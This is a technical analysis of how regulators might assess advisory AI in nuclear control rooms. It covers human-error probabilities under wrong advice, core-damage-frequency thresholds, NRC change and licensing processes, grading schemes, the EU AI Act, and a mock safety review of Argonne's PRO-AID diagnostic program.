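Here f × b is 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (revised January 2018) gives a scale for judging the result. Its guidelines are for changes to a plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which its license is based, but the scale is useful even for an advisory tool that would not involve such a change. The NRC counts an increase below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small. It considers an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ only if the plant can reasonably show that its total CDF is below 10⁻⁴, and would not normally consider an increase above 10⁻⁵.

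| Share of advice that is wrong | HEP | Change in CDF per reactor-year | Position on the NRC's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | −4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | A decrease |
| 2.4% | 0.010 | About zero | No real change |
| 5% | 0.018 | +7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Acceptable only with a low total CDF |
| 10% | 0.033 | +2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Not normally considered |

The same calculation in reverse gives the accuracy that a task requires. If the plant will tolerate an increase of Δ, the largest acceptable error rate is

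p_max = (h₀ + Δ/(f × b) − h_c) / (h_w − h_c)

With Δ at 10⁻⁶ and the same three HEPs, the answer depends heavily on what else stands between the crew's mistake and core damage.

| f × b, per reactor-year | Largest acceptable error rate | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 64% |

So 94% is almost enough for the second task and far more than the third requires, while one error in a million is much stricter than any of the three needs. But all three limits are above break-even, so an AI at the limit would make the crew worse at its task. The plant might be allowed to install it but would have no safety reason to. A sensible requirement is therefore the lower of p* and p_max, with some margin.

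It is also practical to test for an error rate of 2.7%. By the 3/n rule, about 110 independent tests without an error would support it, provided that they represent this accident rather than normal operation. But the tolerance has to cover all the AI's tasks together. If the same system advises on 20 tasks and each adds just under 10⁻⁶, the total is nearly 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the NRC would normally consider.

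The NRC treats these thresholds as indicative rather than exact cutoffs, partly because PRA results depend on the analysts' assumptions, and it names the modeling of human performance as one source of uncertainty. It also expects a licensee to show that a change does not significantly increase the potential for human error or weaken the plant's defenses against common-cause failures, so a favorable CDF would not be enough to justify an AI that did either.

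### One failed sensor, two wrong answers

Some argue that even a mediocre AI must help, because a person and an AI together fail only when both miss the same hazard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. Multiplying their miss rates (0.2 × 0.3) suggests the pair would miss only 6%.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are unrelated, and the paper limits its claim to weakly correlated ones. It also assumes that the person accepts every correct warning (h_c = 0) and is no less careful when the AI gives none (h_w = h₀). No AI could do harm under those assumptions, however often it was wrong, so the example can't show whether an AI does harm.

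A shared sensor breaks the first assumption. Suppose the crew and the AI each miss 1% of leaks. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss one leak in 10,000. Now let one level sensor feed both the AI and the panel, and let it fail in a way that hides the leak in 1 case in 1,000, which is part of each 1%. The chance that both miss the leak is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the sensor. Improving the AI's software would not bring the figure below 0.001. The AI can count as an independent check only on what it learns from other instruments.

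Kang and Jang (2006), in *Application of condition-based HRA method for a manual actuation*, studied a similar problem in automatic safety systems. When the sensors or the automation fail, the operator who should step in may also lack the information to do so, so multiplying the two failure probabilities understates the risk. They instead modeled the operator's task under different conditions. An analyst could do the same for an AI, with one human error probability for when a sensor works and a much higher one for when it fails and misleads both the AI and the crew.

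One wrong diagnosis can also affect several tasks. Suppose the plant suffers damage only if the crew fails at two tasks, each with an unaided HEP of 0.01. If those failures were unrelated, their joint probability would be 0.0001. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time lowers each HEP to about 0.006, so it seems to lower the joint probability to about 0.00004. But if the same diagnosis guides both tasks, the calculation becomes

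0.99 × 0.003² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009

The AI has improved the crew's record on each task but made the combined failure nine times as likely. The real difference would probably be smaller, because an unaided crew can also carry a wrong diagnosis from one task to the next. Xing and colleagues require a separate dependency analysis for that reason. When the crew uses an AI, that analysis has to include the AI's advice.

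### One system or two?

Researchers disagree about whether existing human reliability analysis methods can handle wrong advice from an AI. Bye expects them to work, but asks whether analysts can treat the AI separately or must analyze the human and the AI as one system. Bye also suspects that an aid built with AI may fail only in ways that an aid built without AI could.

Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, are less sure that the numbers carry over. Automation normally makes an operator's work easier, but when it fails, the operator has to understand what it has done and correct the problem by hand. Data from traditional plants may not describe that work, and analysts may need new factors and multipliers. Their objection concerns highly automated reactors, so it applies less to an advisory system that controls no equipment. Still, Xing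 and colleagues also accept that new applications may need more detailed failure modes than their method has.

These views can be reconciled, since a method can have a sound structure but poor numbers. A developer can measure p without the crew for a diagnostic program that reads sensors and sends the same message whatever the operators think. The analyst then combines this p with separate estimates of h_c and h_w, and Bye's position holds.

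With a language model that answers questions, the crew helps to produce the advice. An operator who wrongly suspects the flow meter may ask whether it could be faulty, and receive a fluent explanation of how it could. The operator's mistake has then contributed to the AI's. Because p is highest when the crew is already wrong, the analyst can't put a fixed p into the formula, and does need to treat the crew and the AI as one system and test them together.

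### What is known about h_w

There seems to be no published measurement of h_w for licensed crews using an AI adviser, so an analyst has to borrow a value. The illustration's 0.3 matches the IDHEAS-ECA figure for misleading information, but that figure is meant mainly for cues and instrument readings. If the AI is wrong and the panel is right, the crew has conflicting information, for which the same table gives 0.05. If the analyst decides instead that the advice misleads the crew both in understanding the situation and in choosing a response, each of those failures gets 0.3, and their combined probability is 0.51.

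Medicine has a more direct measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which a wrong output overrides an initially correct judgment. This is 1 − q in Lee and colleagues' model. In the medical studies described earlier, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. For a crew with an unaided HEP of 0.01, h_w would be about 0.07 to 0.12 if those percentages count only cases with wrong advice, and higher if they also include cases with correct advice.

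| Basis for h_w | h_w | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-ECA, conflicting information | 0.05 | 15% |
| Clinicians who dropped a correct answer | 0.07 to 0.12 | 10% to 6% |
| IDHEAS-ECA, misleading information, one kind of failure | 0.30 | 2.4% |
| IDHEAS-ECA, misleading information, two kinds of failure | 0.51 | 1.4% |
| Students who followed wrong instructions in the NASA experiment | 0.65 | 1.1% |

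The required accuracy therefore ranges from 85% to 99%, depending on which evidence the analyst prefers. An AI that is right 98% of the time would cut the CDF in the relief-valve example by about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at the lowest h_w, and raise it by about the same amount at the highest. Reporting only one of these results would hide the main uncertainty.

The highest and lowest values are probably both wrong for a reactor crew. The students' figure is likely too high, because a crew that follows a wrong instruction may notice and recover before the task fails. The lowest value applies only if the crew looks at the conflicting instruments, which it may not do. The IDHEAS-ECA values are also partly judgment, because Xing and colleagues built them from data available in July 2019 and filled the gaps by interpolation and reasoning. They give single values without ranges. They also give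 no numerical credit for recovery, so the analyst has to judge how often a crew would reverse a mistake in time.

Newer models of situation awareness do not yet estimate how wrong advice affects the probability of operator error. Chen and colleagues combined 212 event reports from Chinese plants with a simulator study of a ruptured steam generator tube. The study had 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. Their neural network predicted the participants' ratings of their own awareness with an average error of 13.8%. But a self-rating is not an error probability, and people who believe a wrong diagnosis may rate their awareness highly. None of the ten variables the team lists records how operators responded to wrong advice. The model also scores high automation with human oversight as the best condition for awareness, so a confident AI that was often wrong could still raise the crew's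 awareness score.

Measuring h_w directly would need many crews. If 30 crews (all the crews at five plants with six each) received wrong advice in a simulator and 9 failed the task, the 95% interval for h_w would run from about 0.15 to 0.49. The break-even error rate could then be anywhere from 4.8%, at the low end of that interval, to 1.4%, at the high end.

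## How deeply should a regulator review a system that only advises?

A regulator has to decide how closely to examine an advisory AI before anyone has measured how often crews follow its wrong advice. One position is that light review is enough because a licensed human makes the decision. The other is that the depth of review should match the consequences of the human accepting wrong advice.

The argument for light review is that the regulator has already examined the plant's other safeguards. The NRC licenses the operators, and the plant has procedures and automatic systems that work without AI. If those keep the plant safe now, they should still do so after the plant installs software that cannot control equipment. Crews already read manuals and telephone engineers for advice, and the NRC does not review each conversation. The agency accepted similar reasoning in 1982, when it let plants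 build the safety parameter display to a lower standard than safety equipment, provided crews could manage without it.

A slow review also delays safety improvements if the system is good. In the relief-valve example, which uses invented numbers, an AI that was wrong 1% of the time lowered the core damage frequency (CDF) by 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Delaying that AI by two years at 94 such reactors would result in about 0.00075 more expected accidents than introducing it without the delay.

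The case for proportionate review is that the advice influences the person who is supposed to catch its errors. An operator's license is evidence of skill with the plant's existing instruments, but little evidence that the operator would reject a confident wrong diagnosis. In the same example, an AI that was wrong 10% of the time would add about 0.0043 expected accidents over those two years, nearly six times the number the delay would add. A light review might not distinguish the two systems.

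The second position is more convincing because the first assumes that the crew will notice a mistake, which a review would have to establish. The second position still allows light review wherever a crew has the time and the means to check the advice, so it keeps most of what the first gets right.

### What an existing US plant can change on its own

An American plant may not need the NRC's permission at all. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50.59) lets a plant change its equipment or procedures without prior approval under certain conditions. The process runs roughly as follows:

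1. The plant checks whether the change would alter its technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of its license. If so, it needs a license amendment.
2. It screens the change against its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how it copes with accidents. If the change would not adversely affect a design function in that report, or the way the plant performs or controls the function, the plant records its reasons and goes ahead.
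3. Otherwise, it evaluates the change against eight criteria. Four ask whether accidents or equipment malfunctions would become more than minimally more likely or more harmful. Two ask whether the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover the limits that protect barriers such as the fuel cladding, and the methods of analysis in the report.
4. If the change meets any of the eight criteria, the plant needs an amendment first. If it meets none, the plant keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

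The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, NEI 96-07, has an appendix on digital changes, which the NRC endorsed in 2020. Plants can use it to screen changes to operator displays. The screener considers four operator tasks: detecting a change, assessing the situation, planning a response, and carrying it out. They then look for anything that would make those tasks harder, such as a slower response or a new way for the display to fail, and judge whether the effect would harm a design function.

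An AI that diagnoses faults affects at least the second and third tasks. A correct diagnosis makes both easier, but a plausible wrong one makes them harder, and the screener should treat it as a way for the display to fail. A screener who considers only correct diagnoses could reasonably conclude that the change needs no further evaluation, because the AI makes both tasks easier and leaves the old instruments in place. The plant can then install the system without prior NRC review, and an inspector may see the file only later.

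### Grading the human action

When a plant does ask the NRC to approve a change to an operator action that its safety analysis relies on, reviewers can use NUREG-1764, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007). They first rate the action's risk as high, medium or low, using the plant's PRA where possible and their judgment of factors the PRA may not capture. A high-risk action then gets a detailed human factors review, a medium-risk one gets a shorter review, and a low-risk one gets very little.

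Part of that ranking depends on how much the plant's risk would rise if operators always failed at the action. Take a plant with a total CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, of which the relief-valve accident contributes 10⁻⁵. If crews never closed the backup valve, that contribution would become 10⁻³:

(4 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³) / (5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 21

Risk analysts call this ratio the risk achievement worth and commonly treat a value above 2 as significant. Closing the valve would therefore deserve close attention, even though the step is simple.

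NUREG-1764 grades changes to human actions rather than the tools that support them. A plant that added an AI but claimed no change in who closes the valve, or how fast, might never trigger a review under it. A plant that used the AI to justify a smaller crew or a shorter response time probably would. The ranking is still a sensible way to grade advice, because it identifies where a wrong recommendation could do the most harm by preventing an action. Morrow and Hughes Green, who both work at the NRC, report in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) that the agency is updating its guidance on changes to important human actions.

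### Would the 2026 proposals change this?

The reactor licensing rule that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 would keep section 50.59 but amend it in two ways, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). One amendment would let a plant use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase". The other would let a plant change some methods of analysis without NRC review if it had an acceptable program for verifying and validating them and quantifying their uncertainty.

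The first amendment matters more for advisory AI. In the relief-valve example, the same AI could appear to raise or lower the CDF, depending on the human error probability the analyst chose for wrong advice. A plant that chose a favorable probability could calculate a benefit and install the system without prior approval. The amendment would give more weight to one of the least certain numbers in the analysis, and the NRC might not question that number until after installation. The risk figure alone would not settle the two criteria on new accidents and new malfunction results, so an AI that could prompt a harmful action missing from the safety analysis might still need approval.

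The proposal appeared in the *Federal Register* on 16 July, and comments closed on 31 August. The final rule is expected in December, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a forum post summarizing news coverage. The existing section 50.59 applies until a final rule takes effect.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a separate proposal in September would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible. If that led to operators with less training in diagnosis, it would weaken the argument that a qualified human checks the advice.

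### How reviewers choose topics for a new reactor

Different guidance applies to new reactors. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (DRO-ISG-2023-03, interim guidance from March 2026) covers Part 53 applications for construction permits, operating and combined licenses, manufacturing licenses, and standard designs. Reviewers may also use it for small modular reactors and other advanced designs under the older licensing rules. It does not apply to current licensees.

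Human factors engineering (HFE) is the design and testing of displays, procedures, training and tasks to suit the people who use them. The reviewer plans the HFE review in five steps:

1. **Characterization.** The reviewer describes how people and automation will run the plant, and lists the human actions that matter for safety.
2. **Targeting.** The reviewer picks features to examine, based on their risk importance, safety significance and uncertainty, for example where there is little operating experience. Anything for which the applicant wants an exemption must be included.
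3. **Screening.** The reviewer selects which of the applicant's HFE activities to examine for each target, such as its analysis of operators' tasks.
4. **Grading.** The reviewer selects the standards to apply.
5. **Assembling the plan.** The reviewer removes overlaps, checks that the remaining topics can support a safety decision, and sets the methods, staff and schedule.

"Screening" here means selecting which of the applicant's activities to review, whereas under section 50.59 it means deciding whether a change needs a full evaluation. "Grading" here does not mean giving the system a score.

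The depth of the review depends mostly on the last two steps. For a computerized procedure system, for example, the reviewer might use an industry standard to check the design and the NRC's general human factors engineering guide to check how the applicant learned from earlier systems and tested its own. The reviewer can read documents or watch a test in person. An advisory AI that supports an important human action would be a natural choice for review because control rooms have little experience with them.

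Every plan for an operating or combined license normally has to cover how the applicant divides functions between people and machines, its staffing plan, and its important human actions. If the applicant claims that no human action is important, the NRC reviewer still checks how it reached that conclusion. This check is a useful safeguard against a developer who labels a system "advisory" and provides no further analysis.

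The type of reactor also affects the depth of review. As Morrow and Hughes Green explain, Part 53 separates plants that need operators to help control an accident from those that can control one entirely through their own features. Wrong advice should do less harm in the second kind, unless an operator can override those features.

Part 53 also requires a direct indication of equipment status where that status affects the equipment's ability to perform a safety function. An AI's inference that a valve is probably closed does not seem to meet this requirement, however accurate the AI is. The lamp at Three Mile Island was similarly indirect, since it showed that a relief valve had been signalled to close rather than the valve's actual position.

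So the same diagnostic program could get a full HFE review in a new reactor, yet enter an existing control room after a screening by the plant's own staff. The legal reason is that the existing plant already has a license, but the crew's risk of following a wrong diagnosis does not depend on when the NRC licensed the reactor.

### Four factors from condition monitoring

NRC researchers have proposed a more direct way to grade software that monitors equipment. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists the four factors in their approach, which an NRC report covered in February.

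| Factor | Categories | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Risk significance of the equipment | RISC-1 to RISC-4 | More for equipment that matters to safety |
| Function of the monitoring | Descriptive, diagnostic or predictive | More as staff rely on an inference instead of a reading |
| Significance of failure | Incorrect action or malfunction | More if an error could lead to harm |
| Maturity of the technology | Proven or novel | More for a method with little record |

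The RISC categories come from another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.69. Equipment is safety-related if it belongs to the legal category of equipment that the plant relies on in accidents, and safety-significant if it matters to the plant's actual risk. RISC-1 equipment is both, RISC-2 is only safety-significant, RISC-3 is only safety-related, and RISC-4 is neither.

These factors suit maintenance, where staff usually have time to look before they act. In slides from the same meeting, the vendor Curtiss-Wright describes how its software detected that a bearing's oil had become about 20°F hotter. The analysts asked the plant to check the cooler's fan and valves. The actual cause was an oil pump that had tripped without an alarm while the control system still showed it as running. The first suggestion was wrong, but it did no harm because someone checked the equipment.

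When the user is an operator, the grade should be based on the most important equipment that the crew might operate, or leave alone, because of the advice. Grading only the monitored equipment is not enough, because an AI might read a level sensor in a RISC-4 system and conclude that the crew should stop a RISC-1 injection pump.

A reviewer would also need to compare the time the crew has before it must act with the time it needs to check the AI's diagnosis. If an independent check takes ten minutes, a crew with thirty minutes can often recover from a wrong diagnosis, but a crew with five cannot finish the check in time. The grade should also reflect what the crew does when the AI gives no warning, and whether the crew's other instruments share the AI's sensors. Because the four factors do not include the crew's response, the reviewer needs to know how the AI changes human error probabilities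 and, as a result, plant risk.

Maintenance and operation are already hard to separate. Metroscope, another vendor at the meeting, described operators who used its software to find three drain valves left open after startup. Closing the problem valve recovered 6 megawatts of output. That is a good result, but it also shows that a monitoring tool can guide what operators do to a plant.

Participants in the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) also asked what authority the agency has over monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related. The recorded response is that the agency is preparing for applications that use monitoring to meet regulatory requirements, particularly for testing equipment in service. This may leave a gap, because a plant could install an AI for convenience, without using it to meet any requirement, and crews could still come to rely on it.

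### Consequence, autonomy and time

Two documents connected with the UK regulator sort AI systems more generally, though neither sets legal requirements. The 2024 paper by the CNSC, ONR and NRC divides uses of AI into four regions, according to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The 2026 report that Adelard wrote for the UK regulator has four levels based on autonomy alone.

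| | CNSC, ONR and NRC | Adelard |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Consequence of failure and autonomy | Autonomy |
| Human decides | Region 1 if failure has little effect on safety; region 3 if it could have a significant effect | Information or advice |
| AI decides or acts | Region 2 if failure has little effect on safety; region 4 if it could have a significant effect | Limited control or full autonomy |

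The three regulators' scheme is better for setting the depth of review because it includes the consequences, while Adelard's is better for judging what a developer could realistically show about an advisory system. At the information level, the AI supplies facts and the operator interprets them. At the advice level, the AI suggests an action that the operator must actively accept.

Adelard considers a system that only retrieves documents fairly easy to justify. It considers one that processes or summarizes them substantially harder to justify, because an operator may not notice what the system left out. Advice is even harder to justify, since an operator can usually verify a fact by other means but may not be able to tell why the AI recommended an action. Adelard also notes that organizations may adopt AI in order to use less skilled staff, who would be less able to spot its errors.

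The most useful idea in the three-country paper is its distinction between regions 3 and 4. In region 3, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, while in region 4 verification may be possible but not within a reasonable time. A reviewer should treat an advisory AI as a region 4 system if the crew can't check its output in time, even though its low autonomy seems to place it in region 3. If a crew must act within two minutes but needs ten to check the diagnosis, human approval gives little more protection than full automation would. For region 4 systems, the CNSC, ONR and NRC expect either that the AI works properly or that more robust systems can deal with its failure.

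The low-consequence regions also need some care, because an error that looks like a commercial problem can become a safety problem several steps later. In the three regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine could then trip more often, shutting down the reactor each time and putting more demands on its safety systems.

### The guidance the NRC has yet to settle

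An assessment for the NRC, which the agency published in October 2024, examined NRC regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the regulatory framework is generally sufficient for AI, but some areas need clarification. Dennis reports that the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides. These gaps fell into eight categories, including manual actions that the guides only imply, software for critical applications, and a miscellaneous category that covers training and human factors.

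An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It preferred the first five in this table.

| Option | Preference |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Preferred |
| A research information letter, which passes on research findings | Preferred |
| Interim staff guidance | Preferred |
| A desk guide for NRC staff | Preferred |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | Preferred |
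| Revising existing guides one by one | Less desirable |
| Relying on industry consensus standards | Less desirable |
| Changing nothing | Less desirable |
| Making a new rule | Less desirable |

The group recommended that each NRC program use whichever form suits its work, starting with the topics where AI will arrive first. This is practical, since an inspector and a cybersecurity reviewer need different instructions. But it could leave no program clearly responsible for operator advice, because a single system may involve software, human factors, risk analysis and maintenance. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

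### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The European Union's AI Act would probably cover an AI that diagnoses accidents for a control-room crew in the EU. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The Act does not mention reactor control rooms, so a supplier could dispute whether a purely advisory tool qualifies.

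The Act does not exempt a system just because it only advises. Its human oversight requirements expressly mention automation bias, particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. The Act allows exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, which would often include an ordinary document search.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a supplier has to check the amended text before relying on either date. The Act generally would not cover an American plant, but a vendor selling the same system in Europe would have to comply there.

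### Three uses, three depths of review

These classifications combine the schemes above and are judgments, not rulings by any regulator.

| Use | Adelard's level | Three-country region | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure search during planning | Information | Usually 1; 3 for work on safety systems | Light: the plant tests the search and controls document versions |
| Alarm summary during a transient | Information, but processed | 3, moving toward 4 if crews rely on it | Moderate to deep: human factors review focused on omissions |
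| Accident diagnosis with a recommended action | Advice | 3, or effectively 4 when time is short | Deep: independent review of the AI, the crew and the effect on plant risk |

A maintenance planner who uses an AI search tool to find a procedure can open the controlled copy, confirm the revision and ask a colleague before anyone touches the plant. If the work involves a safety system, a missed caution could leave a hidden fault, so the plant needs a firm rule that someone checks the source. The NRC would rarely need to approve the search tool in advance. If operators began using it to choose a procedure during an upset, the plant should classify it again.

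The alarm summary recommends nothing, but it may need more than the light review its label suggests, because operators may not have time to check what it leaves out. If 100 alarms go off and the summary shows eight, checking the other 92 at five seconds each would take an operator nearly eight minutes, which is too long when the plant is changing quickly. The summary's most dangerous error is leaving out the one alarm that contradicts the rest. Keeping the full alarm display in view lowers the risk, and a plant that removed it would need a much deeper review. Under section 50.59, the plant should at least consider whether an omission could make it harder for the crew to assess the situation.

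A system that diagnoses an accident and recommends an action deserves the deepest review of the three. It can give the crew a wrong explanation and a reason to do something harmful, such as cutting emergency injection. The reviewer should grade it by the worst action it could recommend, even if most of its advice is harmless. For an existing plant, a full section 50.59 evaluation seems necessary, and a license amendment will likely be needed if wrong advice could create an accident or malfunction that the safety analysis does not cover.

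A developer can reduce the depth of review by limiting what the system may recommend. If the system identifies a possible open relief valve, it could advise the crew to check the temperature of the drain pipe and leave the choice of action to the emergency procedure. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew loses perhaps a minute, and the temperature reading may reveal the mistake.

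## What evidence would be submitted, and what would reviewers ask?

A developer facing a deep review has to show how the results of many separate tests together support one conclusion about safety. British nuclear companies do this in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, and evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part.

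A developer might claim that an advisory system catches at least nine in ten thermal-barrier leaks between 2 and 50 gallons a minute, and submit 29 simulator runs without a miss as evidence. A system that missed more than one in ten would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. This argument holds only if the runs are independent, the simulated leaks produce sensor readings like those from real leaks at the plant, and the plant installs the version that the developer tested. A reviewer could accept every test result and still reject the claim because nobody had compared the simulator with the plant.

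American applicants normally submit a safety analysis report instead. NRC staff read it, send the applicant requests for additional information, and record their conclusions in a safety evaluation. They need much the same reasoning from the applicant.

### A safety case for a leak warning

The overall claim could be that crews with this system handle thermal-barrier leaks at least as safely as crews without it. Four narrower claims would support that.

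| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it catches at least nine in ten leaks in the stated range | The test runs are independent and represent leaks at this plant | At least 29 runs without a miss; false alarms counted over months of plant data | Every simulated leak started at the same minute |
| Uncertainty: the true leak size is inside the stated range 90% of the time | The tests cover each plant condition separately | Coverage results for steady running, power changes and failed sensors | A good average hides poor coverage during power changes |
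| Basis: an operator can check a diagnosis from the screen | The screen shows the readings that the system used, and another instrument can test them | Stored records that match the display; checks of document revisions and cautions | The suggested check relies on the same faulty sensor |
| Safe use: crews notice wrong or missing advice in time | The crews, displays and time pressure in the trials resemble real ones | Simulator trials with right, wrong and missing advice | The crews knew in advance that the advice would be wrong |

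The overall claim depends on all four being true. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each may be only 80% sure of all four together, because the 5% doubts can add up.

Each claim also has to stay true after installation. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) included this requirement in the mock safety cases described in its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). The developer has to show that the system's requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them.

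ONR also expects companies to compare an AI with the alternatives. For the leak system, an obvious alternative is a conventional alarm set at a lower flow. If that alarm would catch most of the same leaks, the plant probably doesn't need the AI.

The mock cases covered two uses of machine learning, reading weld radiographs and characterizing nuclear waste, with very different accuracy targets. For welds, the target was the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown at 95% confidence. In one waste task, the AI analyzes video of falling sludge and advises an operator how much to put in a storage skip. The preliminary target for that task was to get at least two in every three drops right. A target that low could be defensible only if the operator can manage without the AI.

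ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position.

### The mock review of PRO-AID

The NRC and two national laboratories have tried out this kind of review on a mock application. Vilim and colleagues describe how Argonne wrote the application for an AI safety system, Sandia developed a way to evaluate it, and NRC staff took part. The aim was to document an evaluation process that regulators and companies could learn from.

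The application concerned the sodium purification system at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. American Nuclear Society's *Argonne* (2026) reports that the facility holds 750 gallons of reactor-grade sodium at up to 650°C and has more than 1,000 sensors. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant, and impurities in it can corrode parts or clog narrow passages. A cold trap removes these impurities by cooling some of the sodium until they crystallize. Vilim and colleagues call the purification system safety-significant.

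The mock application used PRO-AID, Argonne's physics-based diagnostic program, to rank possible faults in the system's sensors and components, including the cold trap.

This was a fairly easy choice for reviewers because they could follow the program's reasoning from readings to faults. Argonne researchers have also trained a neural network to spot cold-trap problems from 31 sensors at the same facility, according to EE Power's *Machine Learning Aids Next Gen Nuclear Reactors*. Reviewing that network would have been a harder test of the process.

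Reviewers would first check whether the safety analysis report was ready for review, and then evaluate the system's safety.

### The readiness check

For the readiness check, the team used a scale from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025). Researchers mostly from Sandia and Los Alamos designed the scale to help people trust an AI as much as it deserves and no more. An expert scores the system for one task, on five dimensions with four levels each.

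| Dimension | 1: not addressed | 2: basic | 3: systematic | 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Nobody knows how well it performs | Results exist for a similar task | Results exist for the actual task, with an estimate of uncertainty | Results cover everything relevant, including how well users do with it |
| Bias and robustness | Nobody has considered them | Developers have measured at least one form of each | Developers have measured several, and users know where the system works | Developers have measured all known forms and the errors they cause |
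| Transparency | Users cannot relate outputs to inputs | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have an approximate but faithful picture | Users have an accurate picture and know the reasons for outputs |
| Safety and security | No guardrails | Some protection that users cannot verify | Testers have tried to misuse it; only trusted parties see the inputs | Trusted parties manage all known threats |
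| Usability | Only developers could use it | A basic interface, with training or documentation | Users have tested the interface; training is thorough | The interface adapts to each user |

A system earns a level only if it meets every requirement of that level. Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as an aid for analysts with questions about nuclear science. They gave it level 3 for usability, level 1 for transparency, and level 2 for performance, for bias and robustness, and for safety and security. Performance was limited to level 2 because the available results came from general science benchmarks. The guardrails were good enough for level 3, but safety and security stayed at level 2 because the maker kept its training data private and its protections could not be verified.

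A newer model would probably answer more questions correctly, but its performance score would not rise until somebody tested it on the analysts' task. The 697 licensing exam questions that Hwang and colleagues used would be closer to that task than general science questions.

The performance dimension rates how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is, so a high level does not prove that the system is safe. In the same paper, PhaseNet, software that detects earthquake waves, got level 3 for performance because its developers had measured it on the right task and estimated the uncertainty. They expected it to find 80% of the waves, give or take 5 percentage points. An advisory system that missed one leak in five could get the same level if its developers had measured its performance equally well.

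The scale also leaves out the consequences of an error. A system that recommends stopping an injection pump could have the same scores as one that recommends an order for reading manuals. A system can reach level 4 for performance even if users perform badly with it, because that level only requires someone to measure their performance. ChatGPT's best score was for usability, but ease of use could also make an operator more willing to accept a wrong answer.

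The scale is still useful for deciding whether to begin a review. If nobody has tested the system on its actual task, reviewers can return the application before spending months on it. But Vilim and colleagues give no minimum level for any dimension and no scores for PRO-AID, so another applicant cannot yet tell how ready a system must be.

### What the reviewers asked

The safety evaluation used the same five dimensions but framed them as questions about harm. Could the system behave in ways its users don't expect after the plant installs it? Could an attacker corrupt its training data or alter its settings? Could people misread its output or trust it too much? The team also warned that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system.

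The presentation lists twelve themes from the reviewers' requests for more information.

| Subject | What reviewers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Method | How the team divided its data for training, tuning and testing; how the program did on the test data; how the team verified the physics |
| Behavior | How accuracy changes with each input; what happens when a faulty sensor is removed |
| Use in the plant | The pass mark for deployment; how to check that the stated uncertainty is right; how to set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities; how to decide that a sensor has failed; when to recalibrate; how to fit the system into maintenance procedures |

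Several of these questions are about policy as much as software. Suppose that, without a leak, the difference between predicted and measured flow varies randomly around zero in a normal distribution, and the program checks it once a minute. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above zero, the crew gets about one false alarm per 12-hour shift, and any single check has a 16% chance of missing a leak that adds four standard deviations. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one in 44 shifts, but each check then has a 50% chance of missing the same leak. The program checks again a minute later, so the delay may be acceptable. Somebody has to decide how long a delay the plant can tolerate, which depends on the leak, the crew and the other alarms.

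The question about removing a faulty sensor is worth asking about any advisory system. A program that correctly ignores a failed flow meter may then be unable to distinguish a leak from a second meter fault. The applicant should therefore report which diagnoses the system can no longer make without each sensor, as well as the drop in average accuracy.

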